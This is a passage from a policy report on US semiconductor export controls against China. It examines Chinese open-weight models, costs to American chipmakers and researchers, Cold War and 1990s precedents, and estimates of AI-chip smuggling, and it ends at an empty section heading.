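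### Did the controls push Chinese labs towards open models?

DeepSeek's switch to Huawei chips in April 2026 is close to what the explanation about customers predicts, since it gives Huawei a very demanding user. But the switch does not show how good the chips are. The shortage of American chips may not be the only reason for it, since Beijing has been pressing Chinese labs to move away from Nvidia.

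A shortage of chips might also lead labs to publish open-weight models. A lab with few chips cannot serve many customers itself, but anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Other developers then adapt the model and find ways to run it more cheaply. A Chinese company that has downloaded a model also need not fear that an American supplier will cut off its access.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. They counted how often developers copied projects related to language models in the weeks around the US CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the US export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Copying by developers they classed as Chinese rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, or about one extra copy for every seven projects.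 Copying by those they classed as American rose by only 0.012.

Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and even that depends on a very rough guess about which developers are Chinese. They had no record of where the developers lived, so they counted any copy made in the first 18 hours of the day as Chinese and any made in the last six as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, and if the study does too, its Chinese group includes copies made during the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York.

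Other events could explain part of the rise. DeepSeek released its V3 model about three and a half weeks after the December 2024 controls, and developers worldwide wanted to try it. The study finds that Chinese researchers wrote relatively more papers on making AI run with less computing power after October 2022. But it compares numbers of papers rather than shares, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall.

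Companies also have good reasons, unrelated to chips, to publish their models. A company that is behind can win users by giving its product away. Meta published its Llama models while it could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. China's government was encouraging open-source software as early as 2015. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US government commission on China, adds that Chinese customers are unwilling to pay much for software. It calls whether Chinese labs chose openness or had to adopt it "an open question", and the evidence does not settle it. The controls may have encouraged a strategy that Chinese labs already had several reasons to follow.

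### American companies that use Chinese models

Whatever the cause, the strategy has attracted many users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Luong. Early this year, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one combined index of tests, at about a quarter of the price.

Some of the users are large American companies. In November 2026, a joint report on them by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China said that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes on price and performance. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as the report's main examples.

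Airbnb uses versions of Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. It estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

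The committees' chairmen compare this to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, and a downloaded model will keep working even if Alibaba stops supporting it. The chairmen also worry about hidden behaviour that ordinary tests would not detect, and keeping a model on American servers does not remove that risk.

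Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Such use improves the labs' reputation, and perhaps leads to improvements that outsiders publish, but it brings in no income to spend on research. The joint report says the labs have now started trying to make money from their models. If they succeed, foreign users could begin to fund Chinese research, as sales fund Nvidia's.

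The report attributes much of China's progress to distillation from American models and describes open release as a deliberate state strategy. It does not blame export controls for any of this. Even if both claims are true, the chip shortage could still have made distillation and open release more attractive.

### How long before a delay backfires

Even if export controls speed up Chinese industry, they immediately reduce China's supply of chips. Whether China ends up with more or fewer chips depends on which effect is larger.

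A country makes 4 units of chips a year and could import another 30 every year. Without controls, its own production grows by 50 per cent a year. With controls it imports nothing, but its production grows by 80 per cent a year because its chipmakers have the whole market to themselves. After t years, its yearly supply is:

- without controls: 4 × 1.5^t + 30
- with controls: 4 × 1.8^t

In the year the controls begin, the country has 4 units of chips, compared with 34 under free trade. Four years later it has 42, compared with 50. In year five it has 76, compared with 60, and from then on it has more chips than it would have had under free trade.

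Chips last for several years, so the cumulative total also matters. By the end of year four, the restricted country is 113 units behind. It does not catch up until year seven, when its total reaches 546 units, compared with 437.

The answer moves a lot with the growth rates:

| Domestic growth without controls | Domestic growth with controls | Growth of imports without controls | Yearly supply overtakes | Total supply overtakes |
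|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0% | Year 5 | Year 7 |
| 50% | 60% | 0% | Year 7 | Year 10 |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | Year 6 | Year 9 |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | Year 8 | Year 9 |
| 50% | 80% | 100% | Never | Never |
| 50% | 40% | 0% | Never | Never |

Cutting the boost from 30 points to 10 delays the overtaking by only two or three years, because 50 per cent growth is already fast. The growth of imports makes more difference. If the country could have doubled its imports every year, it would never catch up with what it lost. That case is conceivable for a few years, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to roughly double each year until 2028, but such growth cannot last long. In the last row, the controls slow domestic production by cutting off machines and parts, and the restricted country is worse off on every measure.

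Someone who accepts the top row could still want the controls if they think, as Amodei does, that the next four years will decide the AI contest, but could call the controls a disaster if they expect the contest to last twenty years, as Ding does.

No study provides the growth rates needed for the table. The China Rule study measures patents, and a 41 per cent rise in patents could accompany almost any change in production. The example also assumes that growth of 80 per cent can continue for years. If production stalls at 40 units because the country has no EUV machines, the country never overtakes, however strong demand is. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to grow very little by 2028 because of a lack of memory chips, which looks much more like a stall than like the table's top row.

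## What restrictions cost American firms and research

Controls that bring Chinese suppliers new customers also take customers away from American ones. In a 1958 definition quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2025), the economist Thomas Schelling described export controls as a way to reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify the costs at home, including any loss of the home country's own military strength. Lost profits might be worth accepting for security, but they become a bigger problem if American companies then invent less, since the controls are largely meant to protect a technological lead.

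### From a lost sale to a lost invention

A new chip costs billions to design and relatively little to make, so a modest loss of sales can cut profits sharply. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a design and earns $15,000 on each chip after manufacturing costs. Selling 200,000 chips brings in $3 billion, for a profit of $1 billion. If the company loses a quarter of those sales, it brings in $2.25 billion and its profit falls by three-quarters, to $250 million. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) relies on this effect to argue that lost Chinese sales reduce the money available for the next generation of chips.

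A rich company whose profits fall can maintain its research by paying its shareholders less. A smaller future market is harder to offset, because it lowers the return on new research. If the next design costs $2.5 billion, it is worth developing for a return of $3 billion but not for $2.25 billion, however much cash the company has. Losing customers can also mean losing people who find faults and ask for improvements, though many of the most demanding customers for AI chips are American.

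ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models the extreme case, in which American companies can sell no chips to China. They sold about $77 billion of chips there in 2024 and spent 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research. ITIF multiplies the two and concludes that research spending, then $56 billion, would fall by about $14 billion in the first year. It also estimates that the industry would support over 80,000 fewer jobs.

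ITIF calls the fixed 17.7 per cent conservative, because companies tend to cut research by more than their revenue falls. But the result depends heavily on this figure, and the model does not allow for companies that protect their research budgets. ITIF also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign competitors can take over the lost sales. South Korean companies would gain the most, about $21 billion, while mainland Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion. On these numbers, a complete ban would weaken American chipmakers and mostly benefit allies.

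Actual policy is much narrower than a complete ban. In ITIF's mildest scenario, the United States blocks sales only to companies on its restricted list, and American firms lose $7.7 billion in annual sales and about $1 billion in research spending. That scenario looks too mild for 2025, when Nvidia alone expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

### Suppliers that lost Chinese customers

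*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report revised in 2025, measured what happened to American companies after BIS restricted their Chinese customers. The four economists collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations from the Entity List and two related lists. They used a commercial database of supply relationships to identify American companies that sold to these organisations, and found share prices for 156 of the suppliers.

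In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 per cent more than general market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion for all 156. That total covers listings between 2010 and 2022, so it is not an annual cost. It also reflects investors' guesses about future profits, and is little evidence of the effect on research.

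Crosignani and colleagues used company accounts to compare the suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industries, from three years before a listing to three years after. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent, while their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Companies with high fixed costs would be expected to see profit fall much more than revenue. Spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly, and the economists interpret this as a sign that the suppliers' long-term prospects had not changed much. They did not examine research spending, so their results cannot show whether the suppliers invented less.

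The suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more of these relationships than comparable exporters did, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones with Chinese companies. They may have worried that an unlisted customer would resell to a listed one, or that BIS would list it next. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. The database counts relationships rather than sales, so it would miss extra sales to existing American customers. But the suppliers' revenue fell, so any such sales did not make up for the lost business.

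The study provides limited evidence about AI chips. Its accounting data end in 2022, so it mostly covers the effects of listing companies such as Huawei, before the broad controls on advanced chips. The economists also included in their accounting analysis only the suppliers whose shares had reacted worst to their customer's first listing, excluding 17 of the 156. This probably makes the average loss look somewhat larger, though they report similar, noisier results for all 156.

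The pattern also appears outside China. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper by Basker and Kamal (2026), studies the 2014 controls on exports to Russia. Affected American companies sold less of the controlled goods to Russia, as intended, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. So a control can cost an exporter more than the sales it forbids. Basker and Kamal also find that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

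### Research budgets kept rising

Lost sales could reduce how much American chip companies spend on research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, examined the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares. Schumacher used what managers had told investors to identify the companies the controls had affected. He then compared the research spending and patent filings of the affected and unaffected groups in the two years before and after the controls.

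| Increase over the previous two years | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 Huawei listing | about 30% | about 30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 Huawei listing | 21% | 12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | 68% | 27% |

The result in the last row is less remarkable because the two groups were not alike. The 2022 controls hit companies that sold chips and tools for AI data centres, and demand for AI took off within weeks, which Schumacher offers as one explanation for the result. Without the controls, the affected companies might have raised their research spending by 80 per cent instead of 68, and there is no way to tell from the study. The study also used the index's members as of September 2024, so it left out any company that had shrunk too much to qualify by then.

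Schumacher found no manager who told investors that the controls had reduced innovation, but managers rarely volunteer such information. His figures do make it hard to argue that the controls have already caused a general decline in American chip research. They don't contradict the New York Fed's results, since a company's profits can fall relative to those of similar companies while its research spending grows.

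Marco Macchiavelli, one of the Fed report's four economists, argued the point in 2025 with two CSIS experts, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman. In *Back & Forth 5*, he says export controls hurt the companies whose technology they are supposed to protect. He is also wary of compensating those companies with subsidies, which might go to inefficient ones such as Intel. Girishankar and Borman accept that controls reduce profits but say the important measure is how American companies do relative to their competitors. They worry less about a missed sale to Huawei than about a foreign company making the sale instead, so they want allies to adopt the same controls.

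Borman helped run export controls at the Commerce Department for many years, so he has some stake in their reputation. Still, the reply is a good one on market share, though weaker on research. If American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers all lose the same Chinese factory as a customer, none of them falls behind the others, but all three have less money to develop the next machine.

### Nvidia's lost billions

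When Washington began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) then forecast revenue of $45 billion for the following quarter and said the controls had lowered the figure by about $8 billion, or 15 per cent of what it would otherwise have expected. It also took a charge of $4.5 billion on H20 stock and orders that it no longer needed. Few other customers wanted a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for China, so the common argument that Nvidia can sell its chips to someone else did not hold for the H20, at least in the short run.

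A year and a half later, the $8 billion loss looks much smaller. It equals 7 per cent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026, which was about twice as much as a year earlier. Very little of that growth came from China. Nvidia had assumed no Chinese sales of data-centre chips in its revenue forecast of $91 billion for the quarter to July 2026.

Nvidia did not seem short of money for research either. In the quarter when the H20 controls took effect, it spent $4.0 billion on research, 47 per cent more than a year before, and $14.1 billion on buying back shares. It spent about 9 per cent of its revenue on research. At that rate, an extra $8 billion of sales would have paid for about $720 million of research, or a twentieth of what it spent on buybacks.

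Comparing the loss of 2025 with the revenue of 2026 understates the cost of the controls. If Nvidia's Chinese sales had grown as fast as the rest of its business, they would have risen from $8 billion a quarter to about $20 billion by October 2026. To earn all of that, Nvidia would have needed enough factory capacity and memory to make the additional chips, and Beijing would have had to let them in. Neither seems likely, so $20 billion is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

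Forecasts of such losses have a poor record. ITIF's 2023 paper cited an estimate that Qualcomm, the American maker of phone chips, would lose $11.8 billion of sales in 2024 because Huawei had begun to make its own. Qualcomm's revenue rose by about 9 per cent that year, to $39 billion. After the October 2022 rules, the toolmaker Lam Research warned that it would lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of sales in 2023. Its sales in China rose from about $4.5 billion in the year to June 2023 to $6.3 billion the following year. Chinese factories were stockpiling, so the loss may come later.

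### What happened to satellites and encryption

Critics of export controls often point to two industries that the United States restricted in the 1990s. One is satellites. In 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. American engineers helped find the cause, and a congressional committee later concluded that such help could improve Chinese missiles. In response, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons from March 1999, so an American company needed an arms export licence even to sell a television satellite to Canada.

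The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, reported that the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. It estimated the lost revenue between 1999 and 2009 at $21 billion.

The 1999 rule cannot account for all of this. The association's comparison starts four years before the rule took effect. Orders also collapsed when the telecoms boom ended around 2001, and European manufacturers were merging and improving. Customers worldwide ordered only about twenty large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change market shares substantially. In a 2007 US government survey, companies attributed $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales over four years to the rules. That is about $590 million a year, less than a third of the association's figure, even though the companies had an incentive to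 report large losses.

But some orders clearly moved because of the rule. The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space sold about half a dozen satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, so that customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets. The business ended in 2013, after an American supplier, Aeroflex, turned out to have wrongly classified some of the parts as uncontrolled. By then Congress had agreed to relax the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's lighter controls in 2014, though not for sales to China.

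The satellite rules applied to buyers everywhere, including allies, and gave them a reason to avoid American parts. The chip controls apply mainly to China, but the AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licences, would have been much more like the satellite rules.

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. In the 1990s American companies could sell strong encryption at home but could mostly export only products with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, cracked a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using computers at a few research institutes. Foreign customers had good reason to buy from other countries instead. By 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption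 products from 35 countries outside the United States.

The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted in 1998 that export controls on encryption would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The National Research Council had estimated more cautiously in 1996 that lost sales were at least a few hundred million dollars a year. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000. Foreign companies had won some business in security software, but American companies still dominated operating systems and browsers, probably because encryption mattered little to most people choosing a computer.

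The controls did leave weak code behind, because American companies had built the short export keys into software that websites worldwide used, and many sites never removed them. In 2015 researchers described an attack called Logjam that could force a connection back to this old encryption, and found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

When the United States restricted exports of encryption and satellites, foreign customers could switch suppliers almost at once, because foreign programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics and European companies already knew how to build satellites. Chip controls probably cost American firms less than those precedents suggest, since nobody outside the American supply chain can yet offer a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips in large numbers. The precedents are a better guide to the cost of restricting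 simpler tools and parts that Japanese, European or Chinese companies can already supply.

### What happened to researchers

Restrictions also affect university research, where the United States and China each benefit from the other's scientists. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began to investigate scientists who might have hidden ties to China. By 2023 it had raised concerns about 246 scientists, and 103 of them had lost their jobs, according to the journal *Science*.

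Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang tested whether these investigations affected other scientists too. They compared American life scientists who had co-authored papers with colleagues in China to those who had done so with colleagues in other countries. After 2018, the first group became less productive than the second, especially when the researchers accounted for the papers' influence. The decline was steepest in fields with a lot of NIH funding and many Chinese collaborators. The comparison removes the effects of anything that affected all international research equally, but it may not fully remove those of the pandemic, since China kept its borders closed longer than most countries.

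Flynn and colleagues, who found that Chinese scientists were citing less American work, also found that the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 per cent and their exit rate rose by 10 per cent. That increase is relative, so if 3 in every 100 had been leaving each year, 3.3 would leave now. The fall in productivity is probably the larger loss, because it affects everyone who stays. Flynn and colleagues attribute this fall to a hostile atmosphere, because formal policy changes cannot explain the whole pattern.

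The effect on students may matter more in the long run. Flynn and colleagues found that students of Chinese ethnicity became 15 per cent less likely to start an American doctorate and 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. If 100 such students would once have started a doctorate and 90 would have stayed, now 85 would start and about 73 would stay, a loss of nearly a fifth of these future researchers to the United States. Most of that loss occurs before the students arrive, so the high share of Chinese graduates who stay, which Scharre cites, does not reflect it.

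*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2022) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, run by an advocacy group for Asian American scholars. Some 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists were probably more likely to respond, and many people who think about leaving do not go. Xie and colleagues therefore also tracked departures, by counting Chinese scientists who published their first paper from an American address and later published only from a Chinese one. That count rose, but it includes people who had always planned to go home after their doctorate, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs each year.

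*Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found a drop in joint US–China papers and in the number of authors who held posts in both countries. It tentatively attributes most of the drop to Chinese nationals and Chinese-American scholars who stopped working with colleagues in China. The NIH and the Justice Department had mostly investigated people from these two groups, who could also most easily read Chinese research and recruit from Chinese laboratories.

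Some members of Congress want to go much further. The SAFE Research Act, which John Moolenaar introduced in 2025, would deny federal science grants to researchers who had recently worked with partners tied to China or a few other countries. The House attached it to that year's defence bill, but negotiators removed it in December. The campaign whose effects Jia and colleagues measured accused a few hundred people and frightened many others. A ban on grants could do considerably more harm because it would reach every laboratory with a Chinese co-author.

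*U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, recommends protecting sensitive fields and keeping the rest open. It points out that joint work also lets Americans see what Chinese laboratories can do. In a later brief, the institute adds that censorship and strict data rules put foreign scientists off working in China, and that broad American barriers would cancel out the advantage this gives the United States. Both arguments are sensible, but neither publication estimates how much secret or military knowledge would leak from the open fields. The productivity studies don't measure this either. They count what the United States lost from the investigations but not any theft the investigations prevented.

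### What the whole-economy models assume

Some economists have tried to estimate the cost of technological decoupling for entire countries. In 2021 a team at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) led by Diego Cerdeiro put it at around 5 per cent of output for many economies. In 2022 Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers of the World Trade Organization modelled a world split into an eastern and a western bloc and found losses of up to 12 per cent in some regions. In 2023 IMF staff estimated that trade barriers alone would cost 0.2 to 7 per cent of world output, and that adding technological decoupling would raise the loss to 8 to 12 per cent in some countries.

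Góes and Bekkers estimate much larger losses than ordinary trade models do because they assume that companies learn from their suppliers, and learn more from better ones. When trade stops, so does this learning, and a country falls a little further behind every year. In ordinary models, a country that loses a foreign supplier suffers only a one-time loss from switching to a slightly worse or more expensive one. Góes and Bekkers report that without the learning assumption, the losses would be substantially smaller and would vary less between regions.

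A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. A country's productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, and decoupling costs it a one-off 1 per cent in more expensive goods. It also stops 40 per cent of the ideas that used to come from abroad. After twenty years the loss depends mostly on how much of the country's growth relied on those ideas:

| Share of growth that comes from foreign ideas | Annual growth after decoupling | Total loss after 20 years |
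|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| A quarter | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Half | 1.6% | 8.5% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The models also assume that the spread of ideas depends closely on trade in goods, which is probably true of unwritten skills, such as those Apple's suppliers learned, but not of published patents and papers.

These estimates also describe a much bigger break than the chip controls. American companies' total chip sales to China in 2024, $77 billion in ITIF's model, were about a quarter of one per cent of American output. Even a complete ban on chip sales to China could not cost the United States 5 per cent unless it greatly slowed the growth of American technology, and research budgets so far show no sign of such a slowdown.

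In Góes and Bekkers's model, the largest losses fall on poorer countries, which have the most to learn from others. Supporters of restrictions could find this encouraging, because China would lose more than the United States. The model measures only income, so it doesn't account for the value of a military lead.

*Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) presents a newer model in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could make Americans better off, according to Crosignani and colleagues. If China could no longer make chips, some production would move to the United States, and American companies could charge more. But in the same model, partly damaging Chinese production would leave Americans poorer, and the present controls have done at most partial damage.

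## Whether controls can be enforced and kept up

Export controls are worth their cost only if they keep restricted goods out of China for years, while suppliers lose sales and buyers look for ways around the rules. The United States has tried this on a similar scale once before, against the Soviet Union.

### Forty-five years of CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Most NATO countries and Japan belonged to it, and by 1989 it had seventeen members. Their officials met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that no member would sell to the Soviet bloc. The lists covered dual-use technology such as computers, telecoms equipment and machine tools. CoCom had no treaty because several governments did not want to publicize that they were restricting this trade. A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed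 item, on the grounds that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, members made thousands of exceptions a year.

In CoCom's best-known failure, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. According to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviets down before, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government's excuse was that those machines were only "slightly above" the limit and that CoCom "did not work very well".

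Nobody knows how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics were one cause of an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own programme. The Pentagon later used documents from a KGB source to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since the second implies a lead of eight or nine years in 1978. It also implies that Soviet electronics made about sixteen years' worth of American progress in ten years. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet imports of Western technology in detail, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

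Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: the list of controlled goods grows, some goods get through anyway, and allies quarrel. In the 1980s, for example, the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The first lesson resembles Triolo's complaint about the small yard, but a longer list also makes enforcement harder. Officials have more licences to process, and the firms that obey lose more sales.

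A great deal of Western technology leaked to the Soviet Union. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents around the world were working to steal it. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had acquired.

The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to fulfil the contracts anyway, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

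### Whether the comparison with China holds

The Soviet economy made poor use of the technology it obtained. A factory manager had to meet a production quota, and installing unfamiliar machinery put the quota at risk. In one case, managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns counterclockwise. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western companies had usually moved on to newer technology. The Soviet Union would therefore probably have fallen behind even without CoCom's export controls, so its backwardness is weak evidence that such controls work.

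China is much better at putting foreign technology to use. Chinese firms learned from foreign partners and suppliers, then took over the world markets for solar panels and batteries. SMIC has used older lithography machines to make chips that the controls were supposed to stop it from making. Lind and Mastanduno call the current situation "the worst of both worlds" because China can get restricted technology and knows how to use it.

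DeepSeek's R1 model and Huawei's 2023 phone probably don't show that the controls are failing, let alone helping China. A phone needs one good processor, while a data centre needs many thousands. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. Chinese engineers can be very good at absorbing foreign technology and still lack the machines to produce AI chips in large numbers.

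Smuggling also does less damage to controls on AI chips than to controls on milling machines. One illegal sale of milling machines can give a shipyard better propellers for decades, but a lab that smuggles in a thousand chips has only those chips and cannot make more by taking one apart. An embargo that lets through a tenth of the chips China wants still achieves most of its purpose, whereas one that lets through a tenth of the milling machines may have failed completely. Chipmaking tools are closer to the Soviet case, since each tool makes chips for years. But a chip-printing machine is far harder to hide than a chip, and it needs spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers.

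### How many restricted chips have reached China

Several groups have tried to estimate how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | equivalent of 452,000 H100s | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
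| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | equivalent of 660,000 H100s | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | to November 2026 | more than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | none given |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) examines the trade from both the exporting and receiving sides. On the export side, it adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. It then lowers the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The upward adjustment matters more. If 150,000 of the alleged chips reached China and investigators catch 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they catch 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and settles on about 25 per cent.

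On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a central estimate of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the export side. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two methods rely partly on the same journalism. The estimates in the table are not independent either, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its method for counting dealers from CNAS. The underlying data are also poor. CNAS (2025) found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

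Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips allegedly diverted to China in Epoch AI's export-side figures. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

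In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would have bought the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s, or over a quarter of Epoch AI's total. This separate evidence makes the total more believable, although a gap in trade records cannot show what was actually shipped.

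SemiAnalysis finds a much larger mismatch in trade with Taiwan. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears in China's figures for Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for China. An ordinary office server shipped legally by this route would have the same effect. But the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, so SemiAnalysis thinks many of them are AI servers. It estimates this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Amodei had argued that even $10 billion would be hard to hide, and trade on this scale did show up in customs records.

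*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, is the source of the 1.5 gigawatt figure. It reports that more than this amount of restricted Nvidia chips "still ultimately ended up in China", excluding the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. An H100 uses about 0.7 kilowatts of power alone, or roughly 1.4 with its share of the server, network and cooling. 1.5 gigawatts would therefore power about 1.1 million H100s if the figure covers whole data centres, or about 2.1 million if it covers only the chips. The lower number falls within Epoch AI's range, though the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of another year. The SemiAnalysis figure also comes from a database that the company sells to clients, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

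This evidence suggests that smugglers have brought at least several hundred thousand chips into China, and perhaps over a million. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of the AI computing power in China, but only about 3 per cent of the world's. Smuggling has therefore helped Chinese labs a great deal, but China still has far less computing power than it could have bought in an open market.

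### Why smuggling is hard to stop

Selling restricted chips is not a crime in China, so dealers there have little to fear. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies advertising the chips openly, including one that offered to ship Nvidia servers from Malaysia to Russia. Outside China, smugglers hide behind shell companies. A CSIS study cited by Lind and Mastanduno reports that a shell company can be set up in days but may take years to expose.

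Governments along the route can search shipments. Fortune reported in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia introduced a permit rule later that year. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is about 0.4 per cent of the gap Juniewicz found. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth only $13.4 million in total.

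The inquiry into Megaspeed shows that even a large discrepancy in chip counts does not prove diversion to China. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia's inspections of its data centres found only about 86,000. The allegation is that some or all of the other 50,000 went to China. They could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not count, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them reached China. C4ADS examined Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, but such ties would not establish that the company diverted chips.

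Megaspeed also had a business that did not involve smuggling. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how the company built data centres in Southeast Asia and rented their computing power to big Chinese technology companies. Even if a regulator had found all 136,000 processors in their proper places, Chinese customers would still have been using many of them.

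### Renting chips abroad

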